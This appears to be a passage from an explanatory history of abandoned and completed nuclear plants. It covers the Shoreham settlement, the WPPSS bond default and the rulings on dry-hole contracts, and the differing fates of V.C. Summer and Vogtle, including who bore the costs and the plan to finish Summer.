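Many Long Islanders called the settlement a "sweetheart deal". LILCO had been close to bankruptcy, and its customers, who had no say in building the plant, paid to restore its credit. In 1988, the Public Service Commission's staff replied that the alternatives were riskier. They argued that a takeover by LIPA could lead to years of litigation and a higher price for LILCO's shares, and that LIPA might owe almost $1 billion in deferred taxes. They also warned that issuing at least $8 billion in bonds could raise borrowing costs for the state and its cities. They said customers' bills would probably be lower if LILCO were financially healthy.

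The studies available at the time disagreed about whether a takeover would lower electricity costs. A 1986 panel estimated that it could cut them by 7 to 9 percent and save customers about $3 billion over 15 years. LILCO's 1987 study found that prices would be about 6 percent higher under a takeover, while LIPA's 1988 study predicted savings. LILCO and LIPA were both parties to the dispute, so their studies are weak evidence.

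Later events weakened the staff's case. The tax bill did not materialize, because the Internal Revenue Service confirmed in 1998 that LIPA would owe no federal tax on the acquisition. Waiting also made LILCO more expensive. LIPA proposed paying $21.50 a share in October 1994, up from its top offer of $12 in 1988. Share prices in general had also risen, but customers had spent those years paying to improve LILCO's finances and then had to pay more to buy it. A LIPA study projected that even at $21.50 a share, a takeover would lower rates by about 2 percent for 30 years. However, LILCO might not have agreed to a takeover in 1988, and a hostile one could have taken years.

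Whether bankruptcy would have helped customers is harder to judge. It would have lowered their bills only if the commission had then allowed LILCO to recover less than $4.2 billion. The *Duquesne* decision, issued a month before the settlement, confirmed that states could refuse to let utilities recover such costs. But Duquesne's loss was small for a company of its size, while a $4.2 billion loss might have left LILCO's prices unconstitutionally low. LILCO might also have sought compensation from the governments that had blocked its plant.

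Suppose bankruptcy had permanently raised LILCO's interest rate by two percentage points on $3 billion of debt. That would have cost $60 million a year, or $600 million in present value at a 10 percent discount rate. By this rough calculation, which ignores legal costs and any disruption to service, customers would have saved money if bankruptcy had removed more than about 14 percent of the $4.2 billion from their bills. The claim that bankruptcy would have cost them more therefore depends on the commission or the courts keeping nearly all of that sum in their bills.

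The shareholders' vote is further evidence that the terms were generous. When they approved the settlement in June 1989, LILCO had a finished plant and had held a license to run it at full power for two months. They gave the plant up for $1 because the settlement let LILCO collect most of the plant's cost from customers whether or not it ever ran. Their vote does not prove that the plant was worthless to them, because they also faced a hostile state government that could still try to seize the company.

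## Why did bondholders lose when Washington's nuclear plants were cancelled?

LILCO's lenders had no recorded loss on Shoreham because a state commission could make the company's customers pay. The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a public agency with no shareholders, and no state commission set its prices. When it cancelled two reactors in 1982, its contracts with 88 utilities were supposed to determine who paid. Courts voided those contracts, and WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond payment default in American history.

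### Five reactors for a shortage that never came

The Pacific Northwest got much of its electricity from federal dams on the Columbia River. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold this power cheaply to local utilities. According to the magazine Financial History (2022), Bonneville published a plan in 1969 that called for 20 nuclear plants of 1,000 megawatts each to meet the region's needs through 1990. Bonneville had no authority to build plants, but the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) did. Its members were four cities and 19 of Washington's public utility districts, which are local public bodies that supply electricity.

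WPPSS began three reactors, Projects 1, 2 and 3, in the early 1970s and decided in 1974 to add Projects 4 and 5. Its planners expected demand to keep growing by 5 to 7 percent a year, but actual growth was about half that, according to *Dry-Hole Agreements and Debt Limitation Provisions* (1988), a law journal note. At 6 percent a year, demand doubles in 12 years, while at 3 percent it grows by only 43 percent over the same period.

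Bonneville backed the bonds for the first three projects. It could not easily do so again, because the Treasury ruled in 1973 that bonds for further plants would lose their tax exemption if Bonneville took more than a quarter of the output. So WPPSS needed someone else to guarantee the bonds for Projects 4 and 5. In June 1976, Bonneville warned its customers that it could not meet all their needs from July 1983. A month later, 88 utilities agreed to back the new plants.

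### A promise to pay for nothing

The 88 participants were 28 cities and utility districts in Washington, 16 in Oregon and Idaho, one irrigation district and 43 rural electric cooperatives across the region. All signed the same Participants' Agreement. The Washington Supreme Court's *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983) sets out its main terms. Each utility bought a share of "project capability", meaning the power, "if any", that the plants could generate at a given time. Under a dry-hole clause, the strictest kind of take-or-pay term, it had to pay that share of the costs "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating".

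The utilities also promised to charge their customers enough to cover these payments. If one utility defaulted, the others had to take on its share, up to a quarter of their own obligations. Payments were to begin when a plant started running, in July 1988, or a year after WPPSS terminated a project, whichever came first.

WPPSS could not levy taxes and could issue only revenue bonds, which are repaid from a specified stream of income. An unfinished plant has no income, so the bonds' real security was the utilities' promises. WPPSS held 14 bond sales between February 1977 and March 1981. During construction, it used part of the proceeds to pay interest on bonds it had already sold.

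The dry-hole clause also gave lenders less reason to ask whether the plants made sense. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988) describes how the bonds kept selling as the projects deteriorated. The two main rating agencies rated the bonds A1 and A+ through all 14 sales, partly because of the utilities' promise to pay. The underwriters, which bought the bonds from WPPSS to resell them, did not investigate whether its statements to investors were adequate.

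Insurance companies bought fewer of the bonds after 1979, as costs and interest rates rose. Investment trusts that sold shares mainly to individuals took their place and eventually held about a quarter of the bonds. The trusts competed on yield, and these bonds paid more than others with similar ratings. In late 1979, staff at one firm that sponsored such trusts discussed the projects' problems, and one of them observed that the financing might collapse if the trusts stopped buying. The firm kept buying, relying on the utilities' obligation to pay.

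WPPSS knew of cost risks that it did not disclose to investors. In its own risk analysis, it estimated only a 20 percent chance that the budgets it adopted in summer 1980 would be enough, but it did not disclose this when it sold bonds for Projects 4 and 5 that July. In November, its staff estimated that the five projects would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted. The managing director rejected that figure and adopted an increase of $1.38 billion, and WPPSS never disclosed the larger estimate.

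### How the projects stopped

The estimated cost of Projects 4 and 5 together rose from $2.25 billion originally to almost $12 billion by May 1981. By then, WPPSS had sold bonds worth the whole original estimate, but at the last sale Project 4 was 16 percent complete and Project 5 was 11 percent complete.

Stopping was probably the right decision. Finishing the two plants would have taken nearly $10 billion more. At Pindyck's figure of about $2,000 per kilowatt, they would have been worth $4 billion at 1,000 megawatts each, or $6 billion at 1,500 megawatts each. Some of the remaining cost was interest or spending that was years away, so the total was smaller in 1981 dollars, but it would have had to be at least 40 percent smaller to justify finishing even 1,500-megawatt plants.

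The utilities had begun to doubt the projects months earlier. In October 1980, their representatives discussed slowing or ending construction and recognized that they had to keep the discussion from investors. They asked Bonneville and its industrial customers to share the cost, without success.

In late May 1981, WPPSS's managers recommended a temporary moratorium on construction. Until then, investors had supplied all the cash, and the project had continued through years of rising cost estimates. The underwriters said they could sell more bonds only if the utilities began paying half the interest. Utilities with a large stake refused unless the whole region shared the cost, and the project ended.

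A regional effort to raise money to preserve the unfinished plants also failed. WPPSS terminated both on January 22, 1982, when Project 4 was about 24 percent complete and Project 5 about 16 percent. Under the agreement, the utilities now had to start paying in January 1983, and principal and interest would total about $7.2 billion.

Electricity customers in Springfield, Oregon, had already sued to escape their city's contract when Chemical Bank, the bondholders' trustee, asked a Washington court in May 1982 to confirm that the utilities had to pay. The trial judge agreed, but the state supreme court reversed the decision by seven votes to two on June 15, 1983. In August, according to Financial History, the utilities refused to forward the money for the next interest payment, and WPPSS announced the default.

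### Why the court voided the contracts

Cities and utility districts in Washington had only the powers that state law gave them. They could buy electricity, and Chemical Bank argued that they had done so. The court held that an unconditional duty to pay for no electricity "is hardly the purchase of electricity". In its view, the utilities had guaranteed WPPSS's bonds in exchange for a share of whatever power the plants might produce.

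The utilities were also allowed to build or acquire power plants, but they would own no part of Projects 4 and 5. The court would have accepted substantial control in place of ownership, but it found that the utilities had too little. In most cases, a WPPSS proposal took effect unless utilities holding 20 percent of the shares objected within 15 days. The court thought a part-time committee could not seriously examine reactor budgets and contracts in that time.

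Chemical Bank's other main argument was that the power to provide a service implies the power to pay for it. The court had once let Seattle pledge its revenues to a regional sewage agency on that basis. But Seattle was paying for sewage treatment as the agency provided it, while these utilities had promised to pay even if they received nothing. The court held that the utilities had no authority to make such a promise, even if investors might have refused to buy the bonds without it.

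The utilities could have financed a reactor lawfully under a separate Washington statute, which let them develop nuclear plants jointly if each owned a share and was liable only for its own debts. WPPSS used that statute to sell 10 percent of Project 5 to a private company, Pacific Power & Light. South Carolina and several other states had passed laws that expressly allowed dry-hole clauses. The bondholders' problem was therefore more the lack of a Washington law authorizing the clause than the clause itself.

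WPPSS's lawyers might have discovered this in advance. On earlier projects, they had gone to court or the legislature to settle doubts about the utilities' authority. The SEC staff found that the lawyers did neither for Projects 4 and 5. The lawyers gave investors letters stating that 72 of the 88 agreements were valid and enforceable.

Justice Utter argued in dissent that the utilities had bought a possibility of power, much as someone might buy an option to purchase oil at a set price. If oil becomes cheaper, the buyer lets the option lapse and does not get the money back. The contracts looked sensible when forecasters expected shortages and rising energy prices, and Utter thought the utilities' authority to buy electricity should be read broadly enough to cover them. He added that the legislature had known about the contracts and not objected, that courts elsewhere had upheld similar clauses,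 and that the ruling could make future projects more expensive to finance.

The option analogy is good but incomplete. An option buyer can lose no more than a price known in advance, but the utilities had agreed to pay a share of whatever WPPSS spent. By 1981 the estimated cost was more than five times the original estimate. Utter's point about other courts is stronger, although most of the cases he cited involved different facts.

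Degginger (1984), in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, argued more narrowly that the judges had used too technical a definition of contracts wholly outside a public body's powers, given that the statutes and later acts of the legislature showed approval of what the utilities had done. Washington courts distinguished such contracts from those that were within a public body's powers but improperly made, which a court can sometimes enforce.

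Justice Dore agreed with the majority but went further, arguing that investors should bear the loss because they had bought revenue bonds knowing they were to be repaid from electricity sales. That argument is hard to reconcile with the dry-hole clause, whose purpose was to keep payments coming when there was no electricity to sell.

### The other 60 utilities

The 1983 ruling covered only the 28 Washington cities and utility districts, which had taken on about 70 percent of the cost. In November 1984, the court reaffirmed that ruling and released the other 60 participants from the contract. Justice Rosellini (1984) wrote in *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* that losing the 28 had destroyed the contract's shared purpose, and that everyone had signed on the mistaken assumption that the 28 had the authority to sign. If anyone had accepted the risk of that mistake, he wrote, it was the bondholders, who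 could have asked a court to rule on that authority beforehand.

If some utilities failed to pay, the agreement required the others to keep paying and to cover part of the shortfall, which makes their complete release harder to justify. Enforcing that requirement still would not have fully repaid the bondholders, because the 60 utilities would have covered less than 40 percent of the cost. They were responsible for about 30 percent, and the agreement capped any increase at a quarter of that share.

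Idaho's supreme court reached a similar result on different grounds. Huntley (1983) explained in *Asson v. City of Burley* that the state's constitution required two-thirds of voters to approve any city debt larger than that year's income, except for ordinary and necessary expenses. None of the five Idaho cities had held a vote. Bonners Ferry, one of the five, had 1,906 residents and owed $10.7 million over 30 years, or about $5,600 per resident. WPPSS argued that no vote was needed because the cities would pay from electricity sales and not from taxes. The court replied that the cities would have to raise the price of power they already bought while providing nothing extra. A dissenting judge, Bakes, accused the majority of using hindsight to rescue the cities from a bad deal.

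Oregon's supreme court disagreed with Idaho's, holding in *DeFazio v. WPPSS* (1984) that the payments did not breach the state's limits on municipal debt. According to an annotation in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 261*, it also held that a later statute on power plants had not removed any authority the utilities otherwise had, except where they financed another participant's share. The decision did little for bondholders because the Washington court released the Oregon utilities later that year. In 1985, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the Washington rulings.

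*Dry-Hole Agreements and Debt Limitation Provisions* argues that the cities and districts should have borne the loss because they had promised to pay and investors had relied on that promise. The Washington court reasoned that the promise really bound the cities' and districts' customers, who had not negotiated it and had no control over the spending. Bondholders had at least chosen to lend and received extra interest, although it compensated them for a much smaller risk than the one they were taking.

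### How much did the bondholders get back?

With the contracts void, bondholders could no longer sue for the debt, so they sued for deception. The defendants included WPPSS, the utilities, Bonneville, the engineers, the bond lawyers and the financial firms that had sold or rated the bonds. A trial began in September 1988, and the last defendants settled after the jury had heard one witness.

Judge William Browning of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona approved settlements worth more than $580 million in *In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit* (1989), on top of nearly $107 million he had approved earlier. The total is about $687 million, or 31 cents for each dollar of bonds sold. *WPPSS*, a timeline in the municipal bond newspaper The Bond Buyer, puts the recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar.

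Legal costs explain a little of the gap. The fund that held money for the bondholders had advanced more than $51.4 million for litigation, and the SEC's chairman cited reports that the trustee's lawyers alone had received $76 million by September 1988. These amounts may overlap. Subtracting only the larger one leaves a recovery of 27 cents. Legal costs would have had to take about two-thirds of the settlements to reduce the recovery to 10 cents.

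Unpaid interest matters more. Repaying $2.25 billion through level payments totaling $7.2 billion over 30 years implies an interest rate of about 10 percent. If interest at that rate went unpaid for six years, from 1983 to 1989, the debt would have grown to

$2.25 billion × 1.10⁶ ≈ $3.99 billion.

| How to measure the recovery | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Settlements ÷ face value of the bonds | 31 |
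| Settlements less $76 million in legal costs ÷ face value | 27 |
| Settlements less $76 million ÷ face value plus six years' interest | 15 |
| Settlements ÷ all principal and interest due over 30 years | 10 |

The last row matches the newspaper's figure, which may have been calculated the same way. But this method measures the loss poorly because it treats a dollar of interest due decades later as equal to a dollar in 1989. The third row gives a fairer figure, though fees for the investors' lawyers, which the judge had yet to decide, would reduce it further. Another $100 million in fees, for example, would bring it to about 13 cents.

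No single figure applies to every investor. The claims belonged to people who had bought bonds between March 1977 and the June 1983 ruling, whether or not they still owned them. The judge put those who bought before and after the termination into separate classes, and left it to a later hearing to decide how to divide the money between them and current bondholders.

Suppose an investor paid $5,000 for a bond in 1980 and sold it for $750 after the ruling, and the settlements provided $1,500 for that bond. The original buyer would have lost $2,750, before counting interest, even if they received the whole settlement. If it all went to the new owner instead, that person would have doubled their money. Early buyers also did better than late ones, since someone who bought in 1977 had collected roughly six years of interest before the default, while a buyer in March 1981 had collected about two.

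These bonds seldom made up more than 7.5 percent of an investment trust, so even a total loss would have cost most of the trusts' investors less than a tenth of their money.

### The same agency's other abandoned plants

WPPSS also stopped building Projects 1 and 3 in 1982. It mothballed them, then formally cancelled them in 1994, according to The Bond Buyer. Only Project 2 ever ran. WPPSS had sold about $6.2 billion of bonds for Projects 1, 2 and 3, and in 1988 the SEC staff reported that Bonneville was still meeting its commitments on all three.

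The difference was an arrangement called net billing. Suppose a city owed Bonneville $3 million a year for electricity from the dams and owed WPPSS $1 million for its share of a reactor. The city paid WPPSS the $1 million, and Bonneville cut the city's electricity bill to $2 million. The city spent $3 million and received $3 million worth of electricity, whether or not the reactor ran. Bonneville had to recover the missing $1 million through the prices it charged all its customers.

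| | Projects 1, 2 and 3 | Projects 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | About $6.2 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Who stood behind the bonds | Bonneville | 88 utilities |
| Plants finished | One | None |
| Who bore the cost of the unfinished plants | Bonneville's customers | Mostly bondholders |

These agreements also had a dry-hole clause. But Huntley described them as closer to contracts for buying power, because the cities received electricity in proportion to what they paid. Net billing worked because Bonneville could add the cost of failed reactors to the price of electricity that its dams already produced and people wanted. The bonds for Projects 4 and 5 had no such income behind them.

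Bonneville's backing could cover construction costs as well as bonds. In *Bonneville Power Administration v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, a dispute over the slowdown at Project 3, a federal court held that WPPSS's 70 percent share of construction costs had to be paid through net billing if WPPSS could not borrow the money.

Many of the utilities that escaped paying for Projects 4 and 5 bought power from Bonneville, so their customers still helped pay for Projects 1 and 3. Many of the defendants who contributed to the settlements over Projects 4 and 5 were utilities that the courts had released from their contracts.

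### Borrowing and disclosure after the default

Utter's warning that the ruling would make borrowing more expensive is difficult to test against WPPSS's own record. The agency returned to the bond market in 1989 for the first of 14 refinancings, so lenders were evidently willing to deal with it again. But Bonneville backed the earlier projects, so this is weak evidence of what lenders would have charged for a promise from local utilities alone. The extra yield on the bonds for Projects 4 and 5 doesn't show the ruling's effect either, since it appeared in 1979, four years before the ruling, when the main worries were rising costs and difficulty raising enough money.

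The default had a clearer effect on disclosure. Underwriters of corporate securities are liable for misleading statements unless they have made reasonable efforts to check them, but federal law exempted municipal bonds from these rules. The SEC closed its investigation in September 1988 without enforcement action, partly because responsibility was hard to assign among so many parties. The same day, it considered new rules for the whole municipal market. In 1989 it adopted Rule 15c2-12, which requires underwriters of most municipal bonds to obtain and review the issuer's official statement before bidding for or buying the bonds.

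## Why was the V.C. Summer nuclear project abandoned and Vogtle finished?

Washington's bondholders lost money because courts released the utilities that had promised to pay. A generation later, South Carolina and Georgia gave utilities firmer backing for new reactors by letting them charge customers during construction, but South Carolina's project, V.C. Summer, was still abandoned.

V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia were operating nuclear plants, each adding two AP1000 reactors. Westinghouse designed the reactors and was the lead contractor at both sites. Holt (2017), in *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina*, a briefing for Congress, notes that these were the first American nuclear projects to begin construction since 1978. When Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, both projects were years late and billions of dollars over budget.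 Summer's owners abandoned their new reactors four months later. Vogtle's began operating in 2023 and 2024.

### What the bankruptcy changed

Westinghouse had signed fixed-price contracts, so it had to absorb the early overruns. At Vogtle, Westinghouse and a construction partner had absorbed about $4 billion, Georgia utility commissioner Tim Echols wrote in *Motion VCM 17* (2017). Consultants to Georgia's Public Service Commission traced much of the trouble to an unfinished design. They found that only about 40 percent of the design was complete when construction began, and that more than 12,000 design changes followed (Davis, *Vogtle Expansion Will Continue*, 2017). When Westinghouse and its subcontractor Fluor finally drew up a realistic schedule, it showed a further delay that Westinghouse could not afford at a fixed price.

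Bankruptcy let Westinghouse reject the contracts, which left the owners to pay for any further overruns. Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba, had guaranteed the contracts and agreed to pay $2.168 billion to Summer's owners and $3.68 billion to Vogtle's. Vogtle's owners collected the full amount early, according to Echols, while Summer's owners received 91.5 percent of theirs, or about $2 billion.

Toshiba's payments should not have affected the choice between finishing and stopping. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Public Service Commission stiffs Georgia Power customers, greenlights Plant Vogtle cost increases*, a critical account by an advocacy group, points out that Vogtle's customers would have benefited from the payments whether or not the plant was finished. Yet South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), Summer's majority owner, listed the payments among the factors in its decision,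 and the owners of both projects quoted costs after subtracting them.

The table compares the projects as they stood in the second half of 2017. Vogtle's costs are for Georgia Power alone, which owns 45.7 percent of the new reactors.

| | Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Original completion dates | 2016 and 2019 | 2016 and 2017 |
| Completion dates forecast in 2017 | December 2022 and March 2024 | November 2021 and November 2022 |
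| Forecast construction cost, before Toshiba's payments | $17.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Already spent | About $9 billion | Nearly $5 billion |
| Left to spend, per kilowatt of capacity | About $4,000 | About $3,900 |

The cost per kilowatt is a rough estimate, partly because Summer's past spending includes some interest. But both projects had apparently used about half their money and had about the same cost remaining per kilowatt. Differences in the reactors' condition or remaining cost therefore explain little of why only one project was finished.

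### A partner that wanted out

SCE&G, an investor-owned utility, held 55 percent of Summer. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, held the rest and had no shareholders to share a loss. Santee Cooper had spent $4.7 billion, including interest, and expected to spend a total of $11.4 billion if it continued, according to Power Magazine's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Abandon V.C. Summer AP1000 Nuclear Units, Citing High Costs*. Delays had raised its projected interest costs by 143 percent.

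SCE&G was still considering a cheaper plan to finish one reactor, abandon the other and generate the rest of the power from natural gas. It estimated the cost at $7.1 billion and called the plan "potentially achievable". But Santee Cooper would not pay for even one reactor, and SCE&G could not find another partner. Davis (2017), in *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*, concludes that this more or less forced SCE&G to cancel. Both utilities stopped work on July 31, 2017, when the project was about 64 percent complete.

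All four of Vogtle's owners recommended continuing. They could spread the cost over far more customers, and federal loan guarantees gave them somewhat lower interest rates. Davis notes that the guarantees protected the lenders, not the utilities or their customers. But lower rates matter a great deal to a project with years of construction ahead, as Santee Cooper's interest bill shows.

Both projects also risked losing a federal tax credit for power from new reactors, because neither could meet the requirement to be in service by the end of 2020. Summer's owners counted this as a reason to stop, while Georgia's commission assumed that Congress would extend the credit, which it did in 2018.

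### How South Carolina's law affected the decision

South Carolina's Base Load Review Act of 2007 let SCE&G raise prices to pay for the reactors before they were running. If the company abandoned them, it could also ask to recover its prudent costs from customers. The prudence standard was the usual one, but utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania had been unable to recover such costs because customers there could not be made to pay for a plant that never ran.

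This gave SCE&G little reason to stop early. Its customers were already paying, and more spending meant more capital to earn a return on. If the project failed, customers would probably owe the money anyway. A utility in Oregon with doubts about its reactor could have saved its shareholders money by cancelling sooner, but in South Carolina most of the savings would have gone to customers.

SCE&G's incentives changed when it lost its fixed-price contract. Regulators had approved $7.7 billion for its share of the project, but the company now expected to spend $8.8 billion even after Toshiba's payments. Finishing the reactors would expose shareholders to $1.1 billion of unapproved spending, plus any later overruns. Abandoning them would give SCE&G a legal claim on its customers for the money already spent. Its parent, SCANA, said it would seek to recover $4.9 billion over 60 years.

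As with the reactors cancelled in the 1980s, the value of that claim depended heavily on whether regulators allowed a return. Without a return, $4.9 billion collected in equal installments over 60 years is worth about $800 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

SCE&G soon found that its legal right to charge for the failed project could be hard to use. Nuclear News' *SCE&G withdraws abandonment petition* reports that on August 15, about two weeks after stopping work, the company withdrew its request to abandon the reactors so that state officials would have time to review its decisions. It did not resume construction.

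The law probably did more to keep the project going before 2017 than to end it. Santee Cooper quit the project first, and state regulators did not set its prices.

### Why Georgia's regulators voted to continue

Georgia also let its utility collect financing costs during construction. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023), this lowered the certified cost of Georgia Power's share from $6.447 billion to $6.113 billion, because customers would pay interest as it arose, before it could build up. The saving is less than it appears, since customers had to pay years before they received any power.

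The commission's staff opposed Georgia Power's plan in December 2017. They estimated that finishing the reactors would cost customers $1.6 billion more than getting power from other sources (Flessner, 2017, *Georgia Regulators Question Economics of Completing Nuclear Plant*). They also complained that customers would pay more while the company's profits increased (E&E News, *Vogtle costs too much for customers to bear, PSC staff says*).

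The staff advised continuing the project only if the commission limited what customers would pay, and otherwise cancelling it. Georgia Power wanted approval for $12.2 billion, including financing. The staff proposed an $8.3 billion limit in their written evidence, and Atlanta Progressive News' *Ratepayers, Experts Urge PSC to Cancel Vogtle Nuclear Reactors 3 and 4* reports a $9 billion limit at a hearing. Georgia Power had threatened to cancel the project unless customers covered its future costs, but the staff advised the commission not to take the threat at face value.

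On December 21, the commission voted unanimously to continue the project. It approved a construction forecast of $7.3 billion, which was the company's $8.9 billion forecast minus most of the company's share of the money from Toshiba. The Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that the full cost, including financing, was still about $1.5 billion above the staff's break-even point.

The commission made delay more expensive for shareholders. An earlier agreement would have cut the return on equity in the construction charge from 10 percent to 7 percent in 2021. Echols proposed cutting it to 8.7 percent in 2020 and 5.3 percent in 2021, then by another 0.1 percentage point for each month a reactor was late. The return would never fall below the company's cost of long-term debt. His colleagues made the cuts slightly deeper. Echols did not want to remove the return entirely because Georgia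 Power still had to raise nearly $1.4 billion from investors.

The commission also did not guarantee final cost recovery, and it deferred most of the prudence review until the reactors were ready. Georgia CEO's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Continued Construction of Nuclear Power Plant Vogtle* (2017) reported that the company would collect $1.7 billion less over the life of the plant. Each customer also received $75 in credits, funded by money from Toshiba.

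Georgia Power accepted these terms immediately, which suggests that the staff were right to doubt its threat, though the terms were milder than the staff's. The commission was reluctant to test how far it could push the company. Its chairman, Stan Wise, said the commission was "not going to make a decision to discontinue" and had brought the vote forward to keep the owners from giving up, according to Power Magazine's *Georgia PSC Chair*.

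### What the stopping rule implied in 2017

Echols departed from the stopping rule by appealing to a sunk cost. He said he would not abandon "nearly $5 billion" of investment based on a gas-price forecast.

His argument about uncertainty was better. Vogtle's value depended mainly on the price of natural gas, the main alternative fuel, over the 60 to 80 years the reactors might run. The staff estimated that finishing would lose $1.6 billion if gas stayed cheap. If expensive gas would make the reactors worth, say, $4 billion more, finishing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of expensive gas was above 40 percent. Bradford (2017), testifying for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, was skeptical of this kind of reasoning because gas prices had kept falling despite repeated warnings that they would rise.

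Echols also argued that stopping would be irreversible, while the commission could reconsider later if it continued. But spending on construction is irreversible too. Pindyck's model implies that when uncertainty comes from outside the project, as with gas prices, it may be best to wait. The commissioners, however, thought Vogtle would be too difficult to restart if it were halted.

Summer's owners made a different mistake when they said that stopping would save customers nearly $7 billion. That figure matches Santee Cooper's entire remaining cost ($11.4 billion less the $4.7 billion it had spent), so it leaves out any value the finished reactors would have had.

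The Georgia staff's figures allow a rough estimate of what stopping Summer saved. If finishing Vogtle cost about $3,900 per kilowatt and customers would lose about $1,600 of that, the finished reactors were worth about $2,300 per kilowatt. At that value, finishing Summer would have lost about $3.9 billion, including $1.8 billion for Santee Cooper. This estimate leaves out future interest on Summer and assumes that power was worth the same in both states. It still suggests that stopping Summer was right, though it saved much less than the owners announced, and that Georgia should have stopped Vogtle as well. Georgia Power's own analysis, however, found that finishing Vogtle was cost-effective.

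### Who paid for Summer

The owners had spent about $9 billion, or $7 billion after Toshiba's payments. EnergyTech's *Bringing Back New Generation of “Old” Nuclear* cites reports that customers were left to pay $5.9 billion, which would be about 84 percent of the net cost.

Santee Cooper's customers bore most of that. The utility had spent $4.7 billion and was due about $0.9 billion of the Toshiba money, leaving $3.8 billion of cost and debt that only its customers could pay. If the reported total is right, SCE&G's customers bore about $2.1 billion, less than half of what SCANA first said it would seek. Toshiba's money may explain up to $1.1 billion of the difference. SCANA's shareholders and federal taxpayers probably bore most of the rest.

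Investors lost faith in SCANA, and Dominion Energy, a larger utility based in Virginia, took it over in 2019. SCE&G had transferred its interest in the unfinished reactors to Santee Cooper in 2018.

Customers also sued, alleging that Santee Cooper had kept raising prices for the project after learning that it was no longer viable. In July 2020 a judge approved a $520 million settlement, paid by Santee Cooper and Dominion (*Santee Cooper, Dominion agree to pay $520 million in Summer suit*, Nuclear News, 2020). Dominion's shareholders could cover its contribution, but Santee Cooper had no shareholders, so its customers were likely to fund part of their own compensation.

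Federal prosecutors won fraud convictions against several former executives, and some went to prison. The cases recovered very little money compared with the $9 billion loss.

### Who paid for Vogtle

Vogtle's cost kept rising after the vote. In 2018 Georgia Power added $1.1 billion to its forecast and agreed that shareholders would bear $694 million of it. By 2023 it expected to spend $10.188 billion on its share, after Toshiba's payments and before financing. The usual estimate for all four owners, including financing, is more than $30 billion.

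In December 2023 the commission approved a settlement that put $7.562 billion, or about 74 percent, of Georgia Power's cost into the rate base. The company absorbed the other $2.6 billion. At the 21 percent federal tax rate, deductions could eventually return about $550 million of that to shareholders. Customers also owed financing costs, some of which they had been paying for years.

The $7.562 billion figure was much closer to the staff's $7.3 billion than to Georgia Power's $10.188 billion, although a staff witness described it as a midpoint. The actual midpoint is about $8.7 billion. But the settlement also benefited Georgia Power, because without it the staff would also have asked the commission to disallow financing and replacement fuel costs caused by the delays after November 2021.

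The settlement also accounted for rework, scheduling and low productivity. One witness, Patty Durand, wanted the commission to allow no more than the $6.1 billion certified at the start. The commission gave her testimony no weight, mainly because she had no experience of planning or building power plants. It also noted that she had not identified which management decisions were unreasonable or what they had cost.

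### Does Vogtle look better with hindsight?

Georgia Power spent $2.9 billion more on Vogtle than the commission had forecast in 2017. Finishing its share therefore cost about $6.8 billion instead of $3.9 billion, an increase of 74 percent. If Summer had overrun by the same proportion, finishing it would have cost another $15.5 billion.

The remaining cost of Vogtle was $6.8 billion, or about $6,700 per kilowatt. Before interest, the decision to finish paid off overall only if the reactors are worth at least that much, which is nearly three times the $2,300 per kilowatt implied by the staff's figures. The threshold for customers is lower, about $4,100, because shareholders absorbed most of the later overrun. Demand from data centers has made a reactor that runs around the clock more valuable than it looked in 2017, so customers may benefit from the decision even if it did not pay off overall.

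Vogtle also gave the industry two working examples of the AP1000 and people who had built them. Some of that benefit may go to other companies, including whoever finishes Summer.

### The plan to finish Summer

Santee Cooper kept maintaining the unfinished reactors' equipment. In January 2025 it invited bids from companies that might complete the reactors, and received more than 70 expressions of interest and 15 formal proposals. It chose Brookfield Asset Management, an investment firm that had joined the uranium company Cameco in buying Westinghouse in 2023.

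Santee Cooper approved an agreement in December 2025 under which Brookfield would pay it $2.7 billion in cash if the project goes ahead. Santee Cooper would also keep about 25 percent of the finished reactors without paying for further construction, though that share could change with the final cost. Mitch Davidson, a Brookfield managing partner, named data centers as the main source of new power demand, according to SC Daily Gazette's *Financial backers call VC Summer restart a ‘no brainer’* (2025). He said the existing foundations and equipment should make the work faster and cheaper, but he would not promise it.

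Work at the site in early 2026 consisted of cleaning, inspections, digital scanning and checks of old records. The Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026) shows that Brookfield had applied to connect the reactors to the grid in 2031. According to Santee Cooper, Brookfield had met its initial milestones by mid-2026 and set a target of early 2028 for a final decision. Brookfield has not yet committed money to construction.

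The offer gives a rough price for the option to restart. At a 5 percent discount rate, a payment of $2.7 billion in early 2028 was worth about $1.6 billion in July 2017. If Santee Cooper had expected a 50 percent chance of such a deal, it could have justified spending up to about $100 million a year on preservation. At a 10 percent chance, which seems closer to what anyone would have guessed when electricity demand was flat, the limit was about $20 million a year. Including the 25 percent share would raise both limits, and including any money Santee Cooper could have made by selling the equipment would lower them.

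Other owners preserved unfinished reactors that nobody ever completed. According to *Abandoned Nuclear Power Projects* (Patel, 2018), the Tennessee Valley Authority suspended its two Bellefonte reactors in 1988, when one was 88 percent complete. In 2010 it considered finishing them, and in 2016 it agreed to sell the site to a company that hoped to do so. The sale never closed, and the authority kept the site. The owner of Washington's Projects 1 and 3 kept them mothballed for more than a decade before abandoning them. Summer attracted bidders because electricity demand recovered, its reactor design was still current and Vogtle had shown that the design could work.

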